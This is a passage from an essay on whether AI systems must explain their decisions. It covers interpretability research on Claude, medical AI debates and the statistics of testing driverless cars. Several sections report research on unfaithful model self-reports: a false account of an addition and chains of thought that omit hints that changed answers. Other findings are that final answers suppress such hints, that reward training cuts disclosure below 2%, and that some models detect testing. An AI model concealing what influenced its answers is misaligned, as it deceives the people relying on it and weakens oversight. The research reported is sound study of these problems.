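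Exchanging patterns did not always work. On 50 questions that needed an unstated step like this, it produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another test, the researchers made the same exchange, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and so on. The answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change.

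The lens also misses most of what happens inside the model. Its patterns never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations, and the model can do a lot without them. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a question about each passage. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. According to Anthropic's own summary of the research, a model without these patterns could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more advanced abilities.

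Gurnee and colleagues list further limits. The lens can name only concepts that are a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts are related. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts, and some lists make no sense to anyone. The researchers allow that some of a model's plans may not show up in the lens, because a well-practised process may bypass these patterns. They also studied their own company's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer by an outside author, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

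These results weaken the objection that access never leads to understanding, but they don't remove it. Suppose a bank has a language model read loan applicants' letters. The lens shows "pregnancy" as the model processes one woman's letter, though the written reasons for refusing her mention only missed payments. Engineers could suppress that pattern and see whether the model still refuses her. If it accepts her, they have found a cause that the written reasons left out, and a lawyer could not get this kind of evidence by cross-examining a loan officer. But if the lens shows nothing suspicious, the bank still can't rule out a hidden cause.

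### A false account of a simple sum

Unlike the loan network, a language model will respond when asked to explain an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, compares such an explanation with what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One set of patterns estimated the total. Another worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

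That is how children learn to add at school, and most people would give the same explanation. The model picked up this explanation from human texts, but it developed its own method of adding while learning to predict the right answers. Its mistake resembles that of the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings by quality, because both gave a plausible account of how someone might have done it. But a person who adds two numbers on paper does carry the 1 and can report it correctly.

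### Do models mention what changed their answers?

The model gave its account of the sum after answering. Many newer models write a chain of thought, often several pages long, before the final answer. They can use what they have written to work out the next step, so the text is more likely to reflect how they reached the answer. Developers hope to catch bad reasoning by reading it.

Researchers test this by planting hints. They give a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B. Then they ask the same question but add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model answers C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Unlike the stockings experiment, this test can identify which individual answers a hint changed.

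Richard Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when Chen and colleagues did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public on 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly better. The rate also varied widely by type of hint.

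| What the hint claimed | How often the chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Young's higher rates don't show that models have become more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in his tests, almost twice the earlier figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he used a broader criterion for an acknowledgement. The judging method also affected the results. The overall rate for the same cases rose from 69.7% to 82.6% when Young used keyword rules backed up by a panel of other models. He also ran each question only once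 without a hint, so a few answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint, leaving no influence to acknowledge.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because it can leave something out and still describe steps the model really used. This is a fair point about reasoning in general, though the article tested only fairly small models. It is less help to an applicant. If a bank's model refused her because of a former landlord's remark, its chain of thought could correctly describe how it weighed her income and savings and still omit the reason she needed to know.

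Applicants may not see the chain of thought at all, and the final answer can reveal much less about what influenced the model. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, Young found that the chains of thought referred to the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answers did so in only about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. They may also have left it out simply because the prompts asked only for an answer, not for everything that had affected it.

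Training can also weaken the link between what a model does and what it writes. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that a model rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

### Can a model detect a change in its own activations?

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that these failures result from how models generate explanations. When someone asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and produces more text. If the second run has no access to what happened in the first, the explanation cannot reflect what happened. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain. He thinks they can still help people evaluate an answer.

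His argument depends on the "if". Within a single conversation, a language model can draw on activations that it computed for earlier words as well as on the words themselves. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether it uses those activations to report on itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's response. When asked about it afterwards, the model described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, it described the word as intended. The text was the same both times, so the model must have drawn on its activations.

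Lindsey's best-known experiment tested whether models notice such a change directly. He told them that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. He then added the pattern for a concept on only some trials. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to have detected one. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may have made up the other details they reported, such as a thought feeling unnaturally intense.

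*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models. The models often detected that something had happened but named the wrong concept, usually a common, concrete one such as "apple". This looks very much like human confabulation.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that the models detected an injection. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but included a statement in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often classified these trials as injections too. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when "the text was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer. They may have been reacting to something unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test doesn't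 prove that models can introspect, but they don't claim that models can't.

Other results from 2026 point in different directions:

- *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) has the newest figures. Google's Gemma-3-27B detected and correctly named 33% of 100 concepts that the researchers had not used to choose their settings, and raised a false alarm in only 0.3% of 972 trials without an injection. But it was the only suitable model of those tested that named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than the injection alone would have made it do.
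- In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), none of eight open models gave reports that distinguished a real change from a sham one. Yet in the two models that the researchers examined directly, a simple probe could find the difference in the activations.
- In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had injected a concept while its inner layers carried clear signs of the injection. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in models works, sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with very few extra false alarms.

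A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that nothing happened inside it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) found "gate" patterns in Gemma-3-27B that produce the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates other patterns that suppress these gates, and if the suppression is strong enough, the model answers "yes". Training models to refuse certain requests also seems to hold back correct reports. When the researchers removed the pattern associated with refusing, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, although false alarms also rose, from zero to 7.3%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found components that influence whether a model reports a change, and separate ones that help select which position in the text it points to.

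The detection rates can't be compared with the 13% of swapped photographs that people noticed, because nobody altered those people's brains. The rates also don't show how often a model can explain an ordinary decision. To explain a decision, a loan model would have to identify influences that nobody had planted, which is harder than detecting a strong artificial signal after being warned that there might be one.

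### How people's and models' accounts of themselves compare

People and language models both tend to give a conventional explanation when they have no access to the real cause, and the false explanation can sound as good as a true one. Both also seem able to report on some of their processing but not the rest. For example, people can often say how much they cared about traffic when choosing a home, and Claude models' answers follow the small set of patterns that Gurnee and colleagues found.

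There is better evidence that people know things about themselves that outsiders don't than there is for models. The people choosing homes described their priorities better than onlookers could. Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison using two earlier tests that asked models to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers that had only the input did as well as the models, so the tests gave no evidence that the models had inside knowledge of themselves. But they also cite work by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model with the same information could, though only after training for that task.

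Someone who guesses at her own reasons is at least guessing about a human mind. A language model has learned from the same human explanations, but it may have reached its answer in a way that no person would. When it says it added two numbers by carrying the 1, it describes how schoolchildren add instead of how it did. People therefore have a reason to trust a model's explanation less than an equally fluent one from a person, at least until somebody has tested it.

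But engineers can test it and try to improve it. In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features, and the models then reported those weights accurately. No employer could do this with a recruiter. However, the results hold only for the version tested. A company that rewards a model for giving reasons customers like may also get reasons that are pleasant but false.

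Suppose a bank uses a language model to write refusal letters, and a letter tells a woman that she was refused because of missed payments. The simplest and most useful test of that reason is to delete the missed payments from her file and see whether the model still refuses her. Because the model can give different answers to the same prompt, the bank can run it 100 times with each version of the file. If it refuses her 82 times with the missed payments and 80 times without them, they did not decide her case, however convincing the letter is. She cannot run this test herself, because the bank has the model.

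## Whether good results can replace an explanation

Applicants refused by a bank and patients at a hospital can't rerun the models used on them, but the hospital can count how many of its model's diagnoses were right. If enough were right, perhaps nobody needs to know how the model reached them. LeCun argued this using aspirin and lithium as examples, and the debate has gone furthest in medicine.

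### When theories fail and treatments work

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems in medicine. He started from an old idea of expertise, Aristotle's contrast between people who know from experience that chicken keeps patients healthy and people who also know why. Structural engineers have both kinds of knowledge, since they can calculate whether a bridge will stand and explain each choice in its design. Many people expect the same of doctors, so they distrust a machine that offers only a result.

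London replied that medicine is seldom like engineering, because doctors understand the body much less well than engineers understand bridges. For a long time surgeons removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because participants taking beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more lung cancer than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. The result of a good trial is therefore often more reliable than the theory meant to explain it.

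He added that doctors' own judgement is opaque. Patients often differ from the people in the trials, so a doctor treating an 80-year-old with diabetes and bad kidneys has to estimate how far the published results apply to her. The doctor may not know what that estimate is based on, and an equally qualified colleague might reach a different one.

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London's conclusion that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" if there is no assurance of some benefit to make up for the lost accuracy. Suppose an opaque system finds 94 of every 100 tumours and a simpler one finds 90. A hospital that chooses the simpler one will miss four more tumours in every 100, so it needs a better reason than that its staff like models they can follow.

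London's examples are excellent reasons to run trials, but weaker reasons to accept opacity. The surgeons had a mistaken theory about why their operation would work in the body. An interpretable model comes with an account of how the model reaches its scores, which can be entirely accurate even where medical knowledge is poor. A hospital could use a points sheet that anyone can read and also run a trial to find out whether it works. The hospital has to choose between understanding and results only if the readable model does worse.

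London also wanted strict conditions on opaque systems. Regulators would allow each system only for tasks on which tests had shown it to be accurate. Developers would test it on several different sets of patients, look for situations in which it fails, and compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health. Hospitals would keep checking its performance while it was in use.

### Explanations that imitate the model

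Some lawmakers have tried to avoid the choice by letting firms use opaque models if they attach explanations. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, advised against this. The explanations usually come from a simpler model fitted to the opaque one's outputs, like the tool Peters imagined for parole decisions. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 scans, and engineers find a short list of rules that gives the same answer for 930 of them. Doctors are shown the rules as the explanation, but the network still makes the decisions. For the other 70 scans, the rules describe a decision the network did not make. Even when the rules and the network agree, they may have used different features of the image.

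Babic and colleagues call what the doctors get from this "ersatz understanding". They also warn that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation. Doctors, they add, may fit an explanation into a story they already believe and become overconfident. If regulators approved only models that a simpler model can imitate well, they would exclude some of the most complex ones. This would matter little for predictions based on a few entries in a patient's record, but it could make predictions from images and genetic data less accurate.

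Babic and colleagues would prefer regulators to insist on well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and to ask how a system performs when its intended users operate it. Doctors already prescribe many drugs without knowing how the trials were designed, because they trust the regulator's approval. However, Babic and colleagues report that most medical AI devices had reached the US market through a procedure that requires only substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually with no clinical trial. This supports Topol's complaint about the evidence behind such products.

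The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi has similar worries about overconfidence, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. She thinks explanations are useful for auditing models and catching bias. It makes sense for auditors rather than doctors to rely on them, because an auditor can compare thousands of explanations with what the model does when its inputs change, and a doctor with one patient and a few minutes can't.

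Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing. Suppose a hospital has ten dialysis machines and thirty patients who need one, and it uses a model's estimate of kidney damage to decide who gets them. They think the hospital should use an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it is somewhat less accurate. A patient who is refused a machine can reasonably ask whether the rule was fair, and a high cure rate doesn't show that it was. Hiring is more like this case than like diagnosis, because people also disagree about who should get the job.

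### An AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate

On 20 February 2020 Hinton made the case for results on Twitter. He asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and a black-box AI surgeon who cures 90%. "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" he asked. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay on medical evidence, quotes the question along with a reply from the AI researcher Kate Crawford. She wanted to talk about the 10% of patients the AI doesn't cure. It matters who the patient is, because an AI that had learned mostly from white men might do consistently worse for women and Black people.

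Suppose that 1,000 patients belong to two groups, and that the human surgeon does equally well with both.

| Who operates | Cured in the larger group (800) | Cured in the smaller group (200) | Cured in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI on everyone | 760 (95%) | 140 (70%) | 900 |
| The human on everyone | 640 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 800 |
| The AI on the larger group, the human on the smaller | 760 (95%) | 160 (80%) | 920 |

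The AI has the 90% average cure rate that Hinton gave it, but patients in the smaller group should still choose the human, so the average doesn't show that the AI should operate on everyone. The answer to Hinton's literal question, whether to ban the AI, is still no, because a ban would save 20 people in the smaller group but lose 120 in the larger one.

Crawford's reply doesn't depend on race or sex. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* considers what might make each surgeon fail. If severity is what makes both fail, and the AI can handle more severe cancers than the human can, then every patient does at least as well with the AI. But if the AI fails on tumours with an unusual shape or position, and the human fails on small ones, then a patient with a large, unusual tumour should go to the human. The figure of 80% is also an average over many surgical teams, and some of them may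 cure more than 90%.

The surgeons' averages could even differ because their patients do, as the philosopher Mayo (2022) notes in *The AI/ML Wars*. For example, both surgeons might cure 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones. If the AI operates on 500 easy cases and 100 hard ones, it cures 540 of the 600, or 90%. If the human operates on 300 of each, the human cures 480, or 80%. The two are equally skilled, but hospitals sent the human more hard cases. A trial that assigned patients at random would address this, though trials have statistical limits of their own.

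Hinton's supporters can reply that this calls for more detailed results, not an explanation. If the hospital published cure rates by sex, race, age and type of tumour, a patient could look up the rate for people like herself, and nobody would need to know how the AI worked. This is a good reply for the groups Crawford mentioned, because people already suspect that those groups might fare worse.

Checking results by group works less well for groups that nobody has thought of. Ten yes-or-no facts about each patient divide them into as many as 1,024 groups, more than the number of patients in the example, so the hospital cannot check every combination. The relevant fact may also be missing from the records. Suppose the AI makes mistakes when a metal implant distorts the scan, and the hospital doesn't record implants. Its tables of cure rates by age and sex would show a few failures in every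 row and no pattern. Someone needs at least a rough idea of how the system fails to be able to decide what to count.

People could get that idea without looking inside the network. Surgeons could examine the patients whom the AI failed to cure and notice the implants. Engineers could look for kinds of patient who were rare in the training data, although, according to the essay, this rarity doesn't prove that the AI does worse with them, and only outcomes can show whether it does. Both methods require much less than a full explanation. But the surgeons can use theirs only after operations have failed, so hospitals would like a way to notice problems earlier.

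### The model that thought asthma was good for you

Rich Caruana, who debated LeCun in 2017, has written about a problem that was noticed in time. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is also safer for those patients because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

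The researchers trained several kinds of model, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight and adds up the results. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

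Another method was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. Researchers noticed one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

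The researchers inferred that the neural networks, trained on the same kind of data, must have learned this rule too, but nobody found it inside one. Caruana and colleagues call the inference certain, while Caruana (2017) writes only "probably" in his slides. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as training it again without asthmatics. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy was a good sign. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same thing about asthma, because they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

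An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the danger. Researchers test such a model on patients left out of its training data, but the asthmatics among those patients had also been in intensive care. A model that rated them low-risk would have been right about most of them, which would have raised its score.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a type of model called a GA²M, which works out a patient's risk as a sum:

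log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g₁(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve for one fact, and each g is a coloured grid for a pair of facts. This model had only 56 curves and grids, so doctors can look at them all. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises an otherwise average patient's risk to about 23% or more.

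The curve for asthma again wrongly showed lower risk, and a doctor could fix the error by removing or redrawing the curve. The model also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

London thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from the asthma story. In his view, the model had correctly learned to predict who dies when hospitals treat patients as usual. A hospital could use such a model to look for groups who might benefit from more care. Using it to decide who can safely stay at home would be a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that purpose. If the records had included each patient's treatment in detail, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without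 intensive care. Caruana (2022) partly agrees. His slides describe the original model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

They disagree more about how to catch the problem than about what went wrong. London's restrictions would have kept the networks out of admission decisions until a trial had tested them in that role. But the researchers were planning such a trial, and it would have included asthmatics. The readable rule let them see the problem before any patient was at risk. This seems to be an advantage of interpretability over testing, although a team could also get it by training a readable model alongside a black box and using the readable one only to look for problems. That check would still miss any harmful pattern that only the black box had learned.

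Spotting the error also took medical knowledge, and London's point about failed theories applies to that knowledge too. Everyone knew that asthma was dangerous. The chest pain result was less clear, and Caruana and colleagues wanted somebody to investigate it before changing it. A doctor who "repairs" a surprising but true pattern will make the model worse. London also warned that people who can read a model may mistake its associations for causes and act on them.

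### From accurate predictions to healthier patients

Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could do medicine a lot of good, but deny that accuracy should always come first. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor understands it, believes it and acts on it. Psychologists have found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would lead to better results, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. This "algorithm aversion" is more common among experts and when users find the algorithm opaque.

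A less accurate system could therefore do more good. Suppose an opaque system detects 90 of 100 tumours but doctors act on only 70% of its warnings, so 63 patients get treatment. An interpretable system detects 85 and doctors act on 80% of its warnings, so 68 get treatment. If this happens in practice, always preferring the more accurate system leads to more deaths, and Hatherley and colleagues suggest that this preference may itself be a lethal prejudice. They add that designers would have a reason to build interpretable systems even if the doctors' distrust were irrational, because nobody benefits from a system that doctors ignore.

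They also report interviews in which some pathologists said that an AI which only points to suspicious areas on a slide doesn't have to be very accurate, because the pathologist will examine those areas herself. This is true of false alarms, but less true of tumours the AI misses, since a busy pathologist may look less carefully at areas it hasn't marked.

These are good reasons not to equate accuracy on old records with benefit to patients. They are weaker against London, who asked for trials that measure patients' health, or against Babic and colleagues, who wanted to see results with the intended users. If doctors ignored an opaque system, such trials would show it. Hatherley and colleagues also cite no trial in which patients did better with a less accurate system that doctors could interpret. Interpretability could instead harm patients, because doctors who feel they understand a system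 may follow it when it is wrong. Hatherley and colleagues' argument still gives developers a reason to include an interpretable system in the trial.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

London's charge of lethal prejudice applies only if the simpler model is less accurate. Rudin (2018), a computer scientist, said in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age, income or number of arrests. Many people assume that machine-learning methods must become less accurate as they become easier to explain, but she called it a myth that there is *necessarily* such a trade-off. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, had published a graph showing the trade-off, and Rudin pointed out that the graph was not based on data and had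 no units on its axes.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. She reports that three short rules based on age and number of past crimes are just as accurate. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Typing errors can therefore make a model less accurate in use than it was in testing, and a defendant who can't see the calculation is unlikely to notice them.

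Rudin also argued that being able to interpret a model can make it *more* accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. When the data was left unchanged, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team made much larger gains by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, and trying again. The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model led to a similar discovery. It looked odd because the dataset contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because hospital staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

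The two hospital datasets that Caruana and colleagues studied support her view. The second concerns readmission within 30 days. The table gives each method's AUC.

| Method | Can people follow it? | Deaths from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GA²M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

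The interpretable GA²M came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The comparison leaves out neural networks, but they had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on these pneumonia data, so the GA²M should be roughly level with them. A conference abstract on the same work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, makes this claim directly. The model for the second task is harder to follow because it has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to keep in mind. Doctors can still list the few that mattered most for one patient, for example that he had been admitted 19 times in the past year.

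Later evidence is mixed, but most of the gaps it reveals are small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes an experiment on 16 classification tasks from drug research in which opaque combinations of models were only somewhat more accurate than decision trees and lists of rules. The review also cites a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues report in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) that Kruschel and colleagues found strong evidence against the trade-off in a comparison focused on additive models, the family that includes the GA²M.

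Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods, but no black boxes, on 216 datasets. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as borrowers who will repay and those who won't, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which would do best. So if a firm tries one decision tree and finds it inaccurate, it has not shown that it needs a black box.

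Other results favour the black box. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the most accurate model was opaque, with an AUC of 0.917 against 0.900 for an interpretable additive model. Given 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the opaque model would rank about 17 more correctly. The article describes this gap as a real disadvantage of choosing the interpretable model. It also found that the black box, paired with an explanation method, showed most of what the interpretable model would have shown, at least when the inputs were not too closely related. If this holds more widely, it weakens the objection, shared by Rudin and by Babic and colleagues, that explanations of black boxes are too unfaithful to rely on.

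Black-box and interpretable models are both still improving, so a comparison made in 2018 may no longer hold, whichever kind it favoured. *TabArena* (2025), a large benchmark of 51 tasks with data in tables, found that recent neural networks match or beat the boosted decision trees that many firms use. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. In its developers' own tests, it did better than other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets and equalled the black boxes on some.

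Almost all this evidence comes from data in tables. Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so there is no natural list of facts to put on a points sheet. Rudin believes that engineers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and Hatherley and colleagues cite several studies in which engineers did so. Babic and colleagues expect that it would reduce accuracy. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, still presents accuracy and interpretability as generally opposed, particularly on complex tasks. So London's argument is most persuasive for scans and less so for a loan application with twenty entries.

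Rudin suggested a rule that would fit both cases. For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could use a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. A bank would have to seriously try to build an interpretable model before buying a black box, while a hospital could keep its scan reader as long as no interpretable model matched it. Mayo finds the proposal interesting, but objects that Rudin does not explain how a firm would demonstrate that a model is accurate and reliable.

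## What testing can and cannot establish

A firm that wants to show its model is reliable has to test it, whether or not people understand how the model works. Anyone who follows Hinton's advice to judge AI by its performance also depends on such tests. A test may contain too few cases, or cases unlike those the system later handles. Some newer models can also detect when they are being tested.

### How much a clean record proves

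Suppose a hospital tests a system on n patients and the system makes no serious mistakes. Let p be the true chance of a serious mistake on each patient, and assume the cases are independent, so that a mistake on one patient doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. The chance of seeing no serious mistakes is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The borderline is where

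(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a hospital that sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the system's failure rate is at most about 3 in n. To be that confident that the rate is below the one it fears, the hospital has to run enough trials that a system with the feared rate would be expected to fail about three times.

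A system that makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 test cases could still make one in about every 1,000 cases. A system with that error rate has a 5% chance of completing the test without a serious mistake, and one that makes a serious mistake once in 2,000 cases has a 22% chance. If a hospital then uses the second system on 100,000 patients a year, it should expect 50 serious mistakes a year.

### Driving far enough

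Hinton used driverless cars as an example in his 2018 *Wired* interview. He thought they would be a good thing if they had far fewer accidents than human drivers, even if nobody quite knew how they did it.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Treating each mile as a trial, they found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would mean observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same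 fleet. Crashes and injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars were no worse on those measures. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove the cars safe before their release.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an email to other safety engineers, Thomas (2016) added that test miles count only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as the human drivers they are compared with, and meet them equally often.

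### The record of one fleet

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a page of crash statistics, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the 2013 rate, about three people would have died over that distance with human drivers. Even if no one had died in Waymo's driving, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles needed. Waymo accepts that its cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths.

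The evidence on injuries is much stronger. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compares 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with police records of human crashes in the same counties. It adjusts for the day and hour because Waymo's cars do more of their driving late at night, when human drivers crash more often. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 86% fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 90% fewer that caused serious injury or death. According to *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026), a reprint of a company blog post, the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted the study after peer review.

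Researchers outside the company have found a smaller but still large difference. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from an institute funded by American car insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while people often didn't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By this standard Waymo's cars had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven little.

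The comparison favors the cars in one respect, because nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at the more severe crashes of all the driverless fleets that report to the government. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people in them, the share rose to 44%, so the empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. But these figures measure how often a crash hurts someone, not how often the cars crash. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries.

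*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims that addresses another possible objection, that Waymo's cars are simply newer than most. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features.

The record therefore supports Hinton's example, at least for this fleet on these streets. As Teoh and colleagues note, the human average that the cars have beaten includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but a careful, sober driver learns less from it. The cars can also contact staff for help in confusing situations, so the record does not measure the cars' driving alone.

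Waymo decides whether to release new software by using a "safety case" rather than the crash record. A safety case is a structured argument that sets out the possible hazards, the standard the system must meet for each one, and the evidence that it meets them. Crash statistics come later, as a check on that argument. Engineers do not have to explain every turn of the steering wheel, but they do have to think about how the system could fail before they have any results from the road.

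### Why a short test is enough for a person

A British learner qualifies after a written test and about 40 minutes on the road with an examiner. If she drives 15 miles without a serious mistake, the rule of three shows only that she probably makes no more than one every five miles, which would not be enough evidence on its own to license her.

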